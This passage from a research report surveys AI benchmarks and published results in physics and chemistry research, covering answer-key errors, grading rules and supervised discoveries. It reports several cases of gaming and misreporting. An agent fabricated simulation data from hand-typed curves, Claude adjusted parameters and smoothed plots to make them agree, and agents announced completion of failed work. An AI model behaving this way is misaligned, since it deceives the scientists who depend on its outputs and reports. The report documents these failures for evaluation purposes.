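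Scores on version 2 are higher. When it came out, seven frontier models solved the same 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, according to Artificial Analysis. Each must therefore have scored at least 43%, compared with a best score of 35.7% on the original test. Their actual scores were probably well above 43%, because that figure includes no credit for the other 40 problems. The increase combines the effects of the corrections and the code tool, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

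Artificial Analysis now uses only those other 40 problems in its main index, to keep the test difficult. The same model will score lower on this "hard subset" than on the full set. For example, if one of the seven models scored 50% on the subset, it would score about 71% on all 70 problems.

### What one checkable answer leaves out

Zhu and colleagues marked only final answers because checking every step of a derivation takes an expert's time, and they considered LLM judges unreliable on physics the judges couldn't do themselves. Automatic marking also lets outsiders test new models. These are good reasons, and the long, specific answers make it unlikely that a model will be right by accident. But the faults found in 2026 show that experts also need to check automatic marking of advanced physics.

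The format also limits the work CritPt can test. In the public example, a physicist had already chosen the code, the circuit, the noise model and the quantity to calculate. A doctoral student might have to make those choices, and could ask a supervisor about an unclear convention. Experimental problems can test whether a model can plan or interpret an experiment, but not whether it can carry one out.

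Other benchmarks relax some of these restrictions. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) gives agents more of physicists' tools, although it too marks only final answers. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) contrasts CritPt's tasks with agents that design experiments, run them and analyse the results. CritPt's creators don't claim that it tests all of this. According to The Decoder, they think an assistant for particular steps of research is a more realistic goal for the foreseeable future than an "AI scientist".

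Ansari and colleagues at Yale also set GPT-based agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and by September 2026 the agents hadn't fully solved any of them. This suggests that a high CritPt score doesn't necessarily mean a model can solve open research problems.

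## Physics research from start to finish: reproducing papers and finding new results

Each CritPt problem has a precise question and one checkable answer. A research project also involves choosing a method, running long calculations and noticing when a result is wrong. Agents usually fail tests of this longer process. In a March 2026 test, no agent fully reproduced any of 30 published physics papers. But a month earlier, four physicists had published a new result in particle physics whose central formula came from GPT-5.2 Pro.

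### Reproducing 30 papers

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can recreate the numerical results of a published paper. This benchmark is PRBench-Physics, from Peking University, which is separate from Scale AI's finance and law benchmark. The agent receives the full paper and a list of the data it must produce, and must write the programs from scratch and run them, usually within a few hours. The papers cover 11 areas of physics, and all describe their methods in detail. Experts at the university first reproduced each paper's results, and their code and data serve as the reference.

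The score combines four parts:

score = 0.05 × method + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness.

The method score measures whether the agent identified the right equations and algorithms, and completeness measures whether it submitted every file. Together they count for a tenth of the total, so even an agent that fully understands a paper scores badly if it calculates the wrong numbers.

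| Agent (March 2026) | Method | Code | Data | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex | 78% | 43% | 21% | 92% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 72% | 36% | 16% | 90% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode | 61.9% | 22% | 11.4% | 80.6% | 20.6% |

A run counts as a complete reproduction only if all four parts score above 90%, and no agent achieved this on any paper. An agent could still have matched one of a paper's figures and failed on the others, so the commentary *AI is bad at physics* is wrong to conclude from this that the agents couldn't reproduce any full numerical result. With only 30 papers, zero complete reproductions is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%.

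Many of the mistakes were small and produced no error message. In one task, the agent had to reconstruct a laser pulse from its spectrum but left out a step that puts the data in the right order for the calculation. This shifted the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, outside the time range the agent was supposed to plot, so the program ran normally but gave an intensity of almost zero throughout. In another task, a missing factor of *i*, the square root of −1, turned a whole set of results into invalid numbers.

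Agents also replaced difficult calculations with easier ones. In a paper on atomic nuclei, the forces on the particles depend on how the particles are distributed, so the program has to recalculate both until they are consistent. The agent kept the forces fixed instead. Its total binding energies were reasonable, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, and the tolerance was 0.5 million.

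The most worrying failures involved invented data. For a simulation of many interacting quantum particles, the agent wrote a program that looked complete, but the second stage only repeated the first. It then drew the figures from exponential curves with constants it had typed in, although it had been told not to. Anyone who saw only the finished files could have mistaken the curves for simulation output.

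### Working without the paper

Reproducing a paper tests execution, because the paper has already set the approach. *PRL-Bench* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a research goal but withheld the solution. Its 100 tasks were based on papers published since August 2025 in *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal. Models could run code but not search the web, where they might have found the papers. The benchmark excluded experimental studies and anything that needed large datasets or a lot of computing power.

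The best of six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 44.3 out of 100 in April 2026, ahead of Qwen 3.5 Plus with 40.1 and GPT-5.4 with 37.4. These scores include partial credit for intermediate steps, and the parts of each task are fairly independent, so a model can make an early mistake and still get later parts right. The models' chances of getting an entire project right would therefore be lower.

About half of most models' errors came from choosing the wrong theory or formula, and 20% to 30% came from mistakes in calculation. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with incomplete or unsupported answers making up 64% of its errors. It often restarted a derivation several times and added assumptions to make the result look consistent. In PRBench-Physics, the paper being reproduced supplied the formulas, and agents made errors when turning them into code. Models of early 2026 therefore had trouble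 both choosing formulas and implementing them.

Newer models still leave many investigations unfinished. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* describes an October 2026 test with 50 tasks, mainly on how matter responds to intense or extremely short pulses of light. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 6.3 out of 10, but it fully answered the research question in only 32.7% of attempts, and in all three attempts on only 18% of tasks. It met 86% of the criteria for setting up the physics correctly, but only 53% of those for explaining the mechanism behind its results.

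Across the seven models tested, 36% of the attempts that scored at least 8 out of 10 still lacked something essential, such as a check that the conclusion holds under the conditions in question. This figure is approximate because the LLM judge agreed with physicists on only 76% of the completeness criteria they reviewed.

### FrontierPhysics: results and a manuscript

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding of these tests, appeared in November 2026. In it, 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks covering theory, computation and experiment. The original projects took about 270 days on average and more than 8,000 hours in total, or roughly 140 hours per task. Four of the tasks come from papers published in *Nature*.

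The agent receives the kind of instructions a professor might give at the start of a project, along with any necessary data. It has ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. To pass, its numbers must satisfy every automatic test, and its work must meet every "blocker", a criterion the task's author considers essential to scientific validity. An LLM judge checks the blockers by reading the manuscript, the code and the record of what the agent did. Other criteria measure the quality of work that has passed.

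| Model | Numbers correct | Full pass (Pass@1) | Full pass (Pass@3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 19.6% | 30.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 12.5% |

By late 2026, agents could complete some real projects without help. Opus 5.5 passed 46 of its 168 attempts. Its lead over Astra could be due to chance, because each score has a margin of error of more than six points. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the lead, since the judge was an OpenAI model.

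Attempts often failed even when all their numbers were correct. Opus 5.5 got every number right in almost half its attempts, but about four in ten of those failed a blocker. Among Gemini 4 Argon's attempts with correct numbers, nearly three quarters failed one. If the test had checked only final answers, Gemini would have scored about the same as Fable 5.1 and not far below Astra.

The physicists also read all 168 attempts by Astra at its second-highest effort setting. Poor reasoning contributed to 48% of the failures, poor physical intuition to 34% and weak use of the literature to 27%, with some failures counted in more than one category. Mistakes in the physics itself were less common. In a typical reasoning failure, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the mistake. PRL-Bench had attributed failures to conceptual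 errors much more often. Models may have improved on this since April, but the two teams also classified errors differently.

Errors in the test caused nine of the failures. Correcting them raised Astra's pass rate in that first round from 14.9% to 20.2%, so the original grading had missed about a quarter of its successes. To make the corrections, You and colleagues repaired the faulty tasks and reran or regraded the affected attempts. They did not read the other models' attempts in the same way, so some of those scores may still be too low.

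As a partial human benchmark for FrontierPhysics, the judge also graded the physicists' own papers or manuscripts for 33 of the tasks. These papers and manuscripts averaged 96.2% on the criteria that apply to a manuscript. The result shows that good work can score highly on the rubrics, but each physicist had written the rubric with that work in mind. The result doesn't show how well another physicist would do with the same instructions and ten hours.

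### A formula for gluons

Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate the probability that particles will interact in a particular way. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) is about the amplitudes for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on whether its spin points along or against its motion. According to a textbook argument, at least in the simplest approximation, the amplitude for four or more gluons is zero if exactly one has negative helicity.

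The argument works by counting. Each of the *n* gluons has a polarisation vector, which the calculation must multiply by another polarisation vector or by a momentum. A suitable choice of reference direction makes every product of two polarisation vectors zero, so each of the *n* vectors must be multiplied by a momentum. At most *n* − 2 momenta are available, so the amplitude vanishes.

That choice of direction is impossible when the momenta line up in a special way, because it would mean dividing by zero. Three of the physicists, Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger, thought the amplitude might not vanish in that case. The alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time, so the result concerns the theory's mathematical structure, not a collision that an accelerator could produce.

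The physicists calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. For four, the answer, leaving aside some standard factors, is

½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄),

where each *s* is +1 or −1 depending on the momenta of two gluons. For six gluons there are 32 terms. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) explains what happened next. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions for the case in which one gluon decays into all the others, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. The formula is a product of *n* − 2 simple factors, up to a sign, and always equals +1, −1 or 0. An internal OpenAI model then worked on the problem for about 12 hours, found the same formula and proved it.

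The physicists confirmed by hand that the formula satisfies a standard recursion, which builds large amplitudes from smaller ones. They also checked that it behaves correctly when one gluon's energy approaches zero. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), they spent a week checking the solution and writing the paper.

An earlier version of ChatGPT had failed to simplify the expressions in spring 2025. The published accounts mention no other failed attempts, but they weren't meant to be complete, and OpenAI has an interest in the success. Strominger had carefully chosen a problem that the group could state clearly but couldn't solve. The physicists supplied the question, the gap in the old argument and the small cases, and the models supplied the general formula and its proof. Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, agrees that the model contributed something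 the human authors had not found.

### From gluons to gravitons

The model did more of the work on the next result, in March. The physicists gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it to find the corresponding amplitudes for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that the model solved the problem with a theorem about networks that the physicists hadn't expected, and that it wrote a good first draft of the paper. The model was still extending a known result, with the gluon paper as a worked example.

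*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) derives its main formula in two ways. One starts from a symmetry of gravity and needs some extra assumptions, and the other uses a recursion equivalent to adding up all the relevant diagrams. The general expression for five gravitons has 44 terms, but it simplifies to a product of three short factors in the region the paper concentrates on.

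In August, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) provided another check in *Single-Minus Graviton Amplitudes from Matrix Theory*. They calculated the amplitudes from a different theory and got the same answer in the region they compared. Three of the four authors had also worked on the March paper, but a mistake in the original derivation would be unlikely to reappear in such a different calculation. OpenAI does not say how many attempts at the graviton problem failed.

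### A calculation supervised step by step

Matthew Schwartz, a particle physicist at Harvard, kept a much fuller record of what went wrong. In December 2025 he tried to have Claude Opus 4.5 do an entire research calculation, giving it only written instructions. He says in *Vibe physics*, published by Anthropic, that he chose a project suitable for a second-year graduate student, which he was confident he could do himself.

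The project concerns the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. A single number, the C-parameter, describes the spray's shape. Near a value of 3/4, the usual approximations predict a spike that isn't physically real, and the task was to derive a better prediction. Schwartz first described the whole project in one prompt and gave it to all the frontier models, but they all failed.

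Schwartz then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 draw up a 102-task plan, which Claude worked through one task at a time. After three days it had a 20-page draft that looked professional. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree. For one plot, it had dropped a source of uncertainty as too large and then smoothed the curve. This resembles the invented data in PRBench-Physics, but here an expert was reading the work.

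The most serious mistake was in the formula that the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had carried the formula over from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to confirm the problem, but Claude could fix it once he said which part to derive again. He also had to tell Claude which standard checks to run. GPT and Gemini reviewed the calculations and caught some errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

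The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), gives a smooth prediction without the spike. It took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. Those are his own guesses, but the speed-up would be large even if the true times were half as long.

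### Results from the second half of 2026

*Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI* (Skuse, 2026) reported in July that Giorgio Parisi, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Francesco Zamponi had explained, with Claude's help, a mathematical relationship they had found about ten years earlier. The relationship comes from the physics of jamming, in which loose particles such as grains of sand lock into a rigid mass. As with the gluons, the physicists had already found the pattern and knew exactly what needed explaining.

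OpenAI announced further physics results in October, according to *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026). In November, the Russian news report *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (Antipov, 2026) described an OpenAI model's progress on a million-dollar prize problem about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind the strong nuclear force. Antipov adds that nobody can fully follow the model's proof. A proof checker can confirm that every step is valid, but physicists would still have to check that the formal statement describes the physics they care about.

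### Why models can fail the tests and still find new results

The two kinds of evidence differ mainly in who chose the problem, who was watching and how easily someone could check the answer. The age of the models doesn't explain the contrast, since GPT-5.2 Pro found the gluon formula only weeks before GPT-5.3-Codex failed to reproduce any papers.

Published successes can't show how often language models succeed at physics research, because physicists can drop unpromising problems and the failures don't become papers. A benchmark, by contrast, counts every failure. Schwartz writes that most of the ambitious problems he has since tried with language models fail.

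Schwartz's project shows how much supervision matters, because he tried the same problem with and without it. Given only one prompt, the models would have scored zero on a test like FrontierPhysics, but one of them produced a publishable paper when an expert divided up the work and caught the central mistake.

Supervision matters more in longer projects. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If nobody catches the errors, all 20 steps will be right in 36% of attempts. If a physicist finds and corrects half the errors, the share rises to 60%. Repeated attempts also help if someone can recognise a correct one. Opus 5.5 passed 27% of its individual attempts on FrontierPhysics but solved 45% of the tasks at least once in three attempts.

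The gluon formula avoided much of this difficulty because the physicists could check any proposal against the cases they had already worked out, however many mistakes the model had made along the way. A simulation can't be checked this way if the right answer is unknown, and a program with a sign error can still produce a plausible curve. Hugging Face makes a similar point about theoretical physics in general, where agents have no experiments, and usually no formal proof system, to show them that they are wrong.

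The tests therefore measure what an agent can do alone, and the published results show what a physicist can sometimes achieve with one. Neither shows how often supervised agents succeed on ordinary projects. To measure that, physicists would have to choose the projects in advance and report every outcome, including the hours they spent checking. Checking could take a long time, since OpenAI says much of the time between the gluon and graviton papers went into confirming derivations and writing up, and Schwartz ended up checking every step himself.

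## Chemistry: exam questions, research questions and laboratory-data workflows

The main chemistry benchmarks compare a model's answer with one that an expert has already written. They don't include laboratory experiments, although a chemist who predicts the product of a new reaction usually has to run the reaction to check. On advanced exam questions with expert-written answers, the best models of November 2026 scored about 80%. On tasks that required a complete analysis of laboratory or simulation data, the best models tested in August 2026 met every requirement only about one time in five.

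### Models against chemists

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with 19 chemists. Its benchmark, ChemBench, has 2,788 questions on undergraduate and graduate chemistry, about nine in ten of them multiple choice. The team wrote or collected 1,039 by hand, from sources such as university exams, and generated the rest partly with code. The chemists answered 236 of the questions. For some of these they could use web search and drawing software, but not language models.

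The best model at the time, o1-preview, answered almost twice as many questions correctly as the best chemist, and many other models beat the chemists' average. But few of the chemists were experienced professionals. Of the 16 who described their background, 13 were doctoral students, two were beyond a first postdoc and one had a bachelor's degree. The chemists also had to answer questions from all of chemistry, while a working chemist usually knows one part well, so a model could beat an organic chemist overall and still be worse at organic chemistry.

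The models did well on questions like those in textbooks or official exams. On questions from a certification exam under Germany's Chemical Prohibition Ordinance, GPT-4 scored 71%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61% and the chemists 3%, presumably because the chemists hadn't studied for it. But the models did poorly on chemical safety overall, so passing the certification exam was a poor guide to whether their safety advice was reliable.

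The models also had trouble with the structure of molecules. o1-preview correctly answered only 22% of questions about how many signals a molecule's hydrogen atoms produce in a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. The number depends on the molecule's symmetry. For example, *p*-xylene has ten hydrogen atoms but gives only two signals, because the six in its side groups are equivalent and so are the four on its ring. The chemists saw drawings, which make such symmetry easy to spot, while the models received SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text, such as Cc1ccc(C)cc1 for *p*-xylene. This put the models at a disadvantage, but chemists' software often gives molecules to models in this form.

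Models trained to reason before answering do much better on questions about molecular structure. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, tested models without tools on 816 short-answer questions about organic molecules. Three reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 50% to 57% right in their highest reasoning modes. Models without this training got 3% to 7%.

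Mirza and colleagues also asked some models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. On seven questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 1 for the only question it answered correctly and an average of 4 for the six it got wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were better on average but still sometimes misleading. A chemist could not have used such ratings to decide which answers to check. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

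Some of the mistakes came from missing facts, and a system that could search scientific papers didn't fix them. The facts were in specialised databases such as PubChem, which the chemists had used. A model with access to those databases would probably have scored higher.

### SUPERChem and the reasoning path

In December 2025, Peking University (2025) released SUPERChem, a set of 500 harder questions from unpublished exams and adapted scientific papers. The questions cover the structure of substances, reactions, calculations and experimental design. GPT-5 got 38.5% right, slightly less than the 40.3% that the university's second-year chemistry students scored without books.

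SUPERChem also measures reasoning path fidelity, which is how closely a model's reasoning follows the checkpoints in an expert's solution to each question. A model that gets the second of three consecutive reactions wrong but still picks the correct final product would earn full credit for accuracy but lose fidelity. DeepSeek-V3.1-Think had lower fidelity than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro despite similar accuracy, which Peking University interprets as a sign of shortcuts. A model could also lose fidelity by taking a valid route that the expert hadn't considered. Models most often went wrong when predicting a product's structure, explaining how a reaction happens, or relating a molecule's structure to its effects.

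By November 2026 Mercor listed far higher scores of 80.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 79.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 77.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Mercor says it scores the reasoning path as well as the final answer, so these figures may not be directly comparable with GPT-5's 38.5% for accuracy. The difference is still large enough to show that models have clearly improved, although some of it may come from training on the questions, which have been public since the launch. The human figure is a low standard for professional work because it comes from students halfway through a degree.

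### Errors in the answer key

Scores like these are reliable only if the official answers are correct. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, ran its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed that some official answers looked wrong. It then checked the answers using human reviewers and AI. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

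The way the organisers chose questions probably made this worse. *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that they accepted only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes the solved questions and keeps 190 sound ones. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

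Scale AI, which helped create the exam, responded with its own check and found an error rate of 18%, according to a September 2025 update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a LessWrong forum post. The two estimates could differ because reviewers must judge when an answer is misleading and how much weight to give a paper that contradicts it. A model that got no credit on the faulty questions could score at most 71% in the affected subjects by FutureHouse's estimate, or 82% by Scale AI's.

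The effect on the overall score is smaller. QMUL's *Søren Riis and Marc Roth are joint winners*, an article from two contributors' university, says the remaining errors are mainly in chemistry and biology. Most of the exam is about other subjects, and the top score on Mercor's list in November 2026 was 57.9%. But a separate chemistry score calculated from the original questions would be misleading. FutureHouse has checked and published a smaller set of questions.

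### FrontierScience: olympiad problems and research tasks

OpenAI's FrontierScience tests physics, chemistry and biology with 100 olympiad problems and 60 research tasks. (FrontierScience Bench, also from 2025, is a different benchmark.) In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research tasks. Forty-two former olympiad medallists and coaches wrote the problems, and 45 scientists wrote the research tasks (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *FrontierScience*). Each research task should take a scientist at least three to five hours.

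The olympiad problems have short answers. In a physics example, two masses a distance R apart circle each other, and the task is to find where a small third object, on the far side of the heavier mass, could keep its position relative to both. If the lighter mass is a small fraction α of the total, the answer is R(1 + 5α/12) from the centre of mass. In a chemistry example, the task is to work out the structures of five compounds from clues. The first has a molar mass of 96.08 grams per mole and comes from five-carbon sugars, which identifies it as furfural.

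The research tasks ask for an explanation or a derivation, and an answer needs seven of the rubric's ten points to count as solved. OpenAI illustrates this with a question about phthalocyanines, the family of dyes mentioned earlier. The task is to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in the dye's ring affects its properties, and how chemists make the changed versions. OpenAI shows the marks that one response received on five criteria, each worth a point:

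| Topic | What a full point requires | Points awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional synthesis | Explains why it gives little control over these nitrogen atoms | 1 |
| New synthesis | Describes it and explains what determines the outcome | 0 |
| Magnetic resonance | Explains what the signals reveal about the ring's electrons | 0.5 |
| Electrochemistry | Links the measurements to changes in the number of electrons | 0.5 |
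| Reactivity | Explains why one version reacts so easily, and how | 0 |

The response has two of the first five points, so it needs all of the other five to reach seven. If it drops another half point, it ends with 6.5 and counts as a failure. A model that scored 6.5 on every task would have a mean score of 65% and a success rate of zero. GPT-5.2's 25% is therefore a success rate, not the share of points it earned. A passing answer can also be seriously incomplete, since it may lack three points' worth of the expected content.

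This response lost points largely because it discussed the wrong molecules. An ordinary phthalocyanine ring shares 18 electrons, which makes it very stable. The rubric is about rings with 16 or 17, but the response suggested 20 or 22. Its general remarks about magnetic resonance and electrochemistry were relevant enough for half credit. However, the question never says that the changed rings have 16 or 17 electrons, and the models had no web access. To score well, a model had to already know the chemistry the question's writer had in mind or work it out from few clues. A chemist doing this task would normally look up the research first.

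The question writers tried their drafts on OpenAI's own models and discarded or changed tasks that the models did well on, so Wang and colleagues expect the test to be biased against those models. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this kind of filter can also let faulty questions through, although at least two other experts reviewed each research task.

OpenAI also chose GPT-5 to grade the answers, which could favour OpenAI's models. GPT-5 tied with the newer GPT-5.2 on the research tasks and beat GPT-5.1, which scored about 19%. OpenAI found this surprising. One possible reason is that GPT-5 favoured its own answers. Wang and colleagues required rubrics on which the judge's marks did not differ meaningfully from a human's, but even half a point can decide whether an answer passes. ProfBench's judge disagreed with experts more often in chemistry than in any other field.

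Models from other companies had a similar gap between the two parts, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports:

| Model (December 2025) | Olympiad problems | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% | 18% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | under 1% |

Models generally did better in chemistry than in physics on both parts, as they did in ProfBench. Biology came last on the olympiad problems and between the other two on the research tasks. But each science has only 20 research tasks, so a score of 25% in one of them could have a margin of error of up to 19 points. In both benchmarks, the chemists may also have set easier tasks.

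More reasoning raised GPT-5.2's research score from 18% to 25%. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists a later score of 38.3% for Meta's Muse Spark, which Meta reported itself and which combines the three sciences. If Meta graded the answers as OpenAI did, Muse Spark is clearly ahead of the 2025 models but still fails most of the tasks.

Like ProfBench, FrontierScience has no human score for comparison. You et al. also note that it doesn't grade how well a model uses the literature or writes up its work. And because an expert already knows what a good answer contains, a high score can't show that a model would make progress on a question nobody has answered. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) also notes this limitation.

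### FrontierChallenge: from data to finished files

A chemist's analysis usually ends in a set of files that colleagues can check and reuse. Su, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested in *FrontierChallenge* whether agents can produce such a set. Their employer, the AI developer Apodex, has collected 300 tasks and released 97, which cover several kinds of chemistry as well as materials and life science. Each task gives the agent a goal, the data and a list of files to hand in. The agent doesn't choose the question or do any laboratory work.

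In one task, the agent follows a chemical reaction with thin-layer chromatography. Chemists put small drops of a mixture near the bottom of a coated plate and let a solvent rise through the coating. Different substances travel different distances and leave spots at different heights. The agent receives an image of a plate with eight lanes, three with reference substances and five with samples taken over two hours. It has to identify the spots, estimate how much of the starting material has reacted and recommend when to stop.

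To identify a spot, a chemist divides the distance it travelled by the distance the solvent travelled. In this image the start and finish lines are slightly tilted, so the agent has to measure them separately in each lane. In an invented example, a spot is 54 mm up the image, in a lane where the solvent started at 14 mm and stopped at 94 mm. The ratio is (54 − 14) ÷ (94 − 14) = 0.50. An agent that used the lines from the other side of the plate, at 10 mm and 90 mm, would get 0.55 and might mistake the spot for a different substance. That mistake would change the estimate of how far the reaction had gone, and perhaps the recommendation.

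The agent must submit a script, five tables, an annotated image, graphs of the lanes and a report, all of which must agree. Other workflows pass data through several programs, and the survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) warns that each transfer can lose information, such as units or a molecule's three-dimensional arrangement. A later program may still run normally on the damaged data.

Su and colleagues count a task as passed only if the submission gets at least 99.9 out of 100 points. They ran twelve models once on each task. These were the best results:

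| Model (August 2026) | Harness | Tasks passed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 20.6% | 87.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | Claude Code | 20.6% | 86.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 17.5% | 85.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 17.5% | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 15.5% | 84.7 |

The two leaders each passed 20 of the 97 tasks. Apodex's own model passed 12.4% in its best configuration, and *Apodex 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the model trails the leading systems, so there is no sign that the company designed the test to favor it. The models were also fast, with half of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts taking less than eight minutes. It would therefore be quick to try a task several times, if someone could tell which attempt was right.

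Results varied widely by field. The highest pass rate and the highest average score in a row may belong to different models:

| Field | Tasks | Highest pass rate | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 60% | 91.7 |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 38% | 93.7 |
| Life science | 10 | 20% | 76.8 |
| Materials characterisation | 22 | 9% | 88.1 |
| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 4% | 87.6 |
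| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 0% | 94.9 |

The best agents passed a fair share of the tasks in both quantum chemistry (calculating how electrons behave in molecules) and molecular dynamics (simulating how atoms move). In analytical chemistry, which includes the chromatography task, only one model passed any tasks, and it passed just one. The best average score there was still almost 88, so the best agents evidently did most of the work but missed something.

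Quantum chemistry and analytical chemistry tasks are graded differently, so the gap in their results does not show that models are much better at quantum chemistry. A program can check most of a numerical result, but an LLM judge has to assess much of a report or an annotated image. The judge found shortcomings in 95% of the failed submissions in analytical chemistry, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry.

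As in APEX-Agents, the strict pass mark also magnifies the effect of the judge's own mistakes. The judge assesses each criterion three times, and the grader averages the results. If the judge wrongly fails a good answer once on a criterion worth more than 0.3 points, the total falls below 99.9. If a task had ten such criteria and the judge made this mistake 2% of the time, a perfect submission would pass all 30 judgments only 55% of the time. Su and colleagues don't treat the differences between fields as a ranking of difficulty, partly because the tasks and their grading differ so much.

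The judge's mistakes don't fully explain the low pass rates. Su and colleagues had other models assess how the agents worked, based on a record of their actions. Agents rated as more careful also tended to pass more tasks. All the agents scored lowest on recognising the limits of their results and what could have gone wrong.

### When an agent says it has finished

A chemist who can't check every file might rely on the agent's closing message. Su and colleagues searched the last messages of 970 attempts, all made with the same harness, for words that indicate completion. Such words appeared in 75.5% of the failed attempts and 90.1% of the successful ones, which gives roughly these numbers:

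| Closing message | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Indicates completion | 109 | 641 |
| Doesn't indicate completion | 12 | 208 |

Overall, 12.5% of the attempts passed, compared with 14.5% of those whose closing message indicated completion. A user could therefore learn almost nothing from the message about whether the work was complete.

The agents weren't necessarily lying. Many failed submissions were nearly complete, and a word search can't distinguish "the analysis is complete" from "the analysis is complete except for one figure". Still, 61% of the attempts that scored below 50 ended with a message of this kind. ChemBench found a related problem when it asked older models how confident they were.

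Error messages did not reliably signal failure either. At least one tool failed in 94% of the successful attempts and 81% of the unsuccessful ones, so successful agents had often run into an error and recovered. A chemist would have to inspect the files, or have a separate program check that they exist, run and are consistent with one another.

### Results from the laboratory

Every FrontierChallenge task starts from existing data, and FrontierScience doesn't cover laboratory work. But Mirza and colleagues cite work from 2023 to 2025 in which language models with tools such as web search and synthesis-planning software designed chemical reactions and carried them out autonomously. A successful reaction is strong evidence that the plan behind it was sound, because the outcome doesn't depend on a rubric or an LLM judge.

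Such demonstrations show that a system built around a language model can turn a request into a real reaction. Like the published successes in physics, they don't show how often it would succeed in ordinary work. Success on a well-known reaction is also weak evidence that the system could handle an unfamiliar one. The models in these studies are older than the ones that reached 80% on SUPERChem, so current systems may do considerably better.

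ChemBench includes a test of whether models share chemists' judgment about which molecules are worth making. It is based on a study in which 35 chemists at a drug company repeatedly chose which of two compounds to pursue. The chemists agreed with one another reasonably well, but on 1,000 of these questions, models that did well elsewhere in ChemBench often matched their choices no better than chance. The answers counted as correct are chemists' first impressions rather than laboratory results, so a model that disagreed with the chemists could have been right. Finding out who chose better would require making and testing both compounds in each pair.

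## How scoring rules and test conditions change the result

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 equalled or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. Surge AI reported that on GDP.pdf, a test of professionals' questions about long documents, the same model met 76.8% of the rubric criteria on average but met every criterion on only 25% of the tasks. Depending on which figure they saw, readers might conclude that GPT-5.5 is ready to replace professionals or that it is too unreliable to help them.

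The table shows one main test from each of the eight cases. The scores are in different units and from different dates, so they can't be used to rank the fields by difficulty.

| Test and field | Source of tasks | Human hours per task | Material supplied | Grading | Human comparison | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
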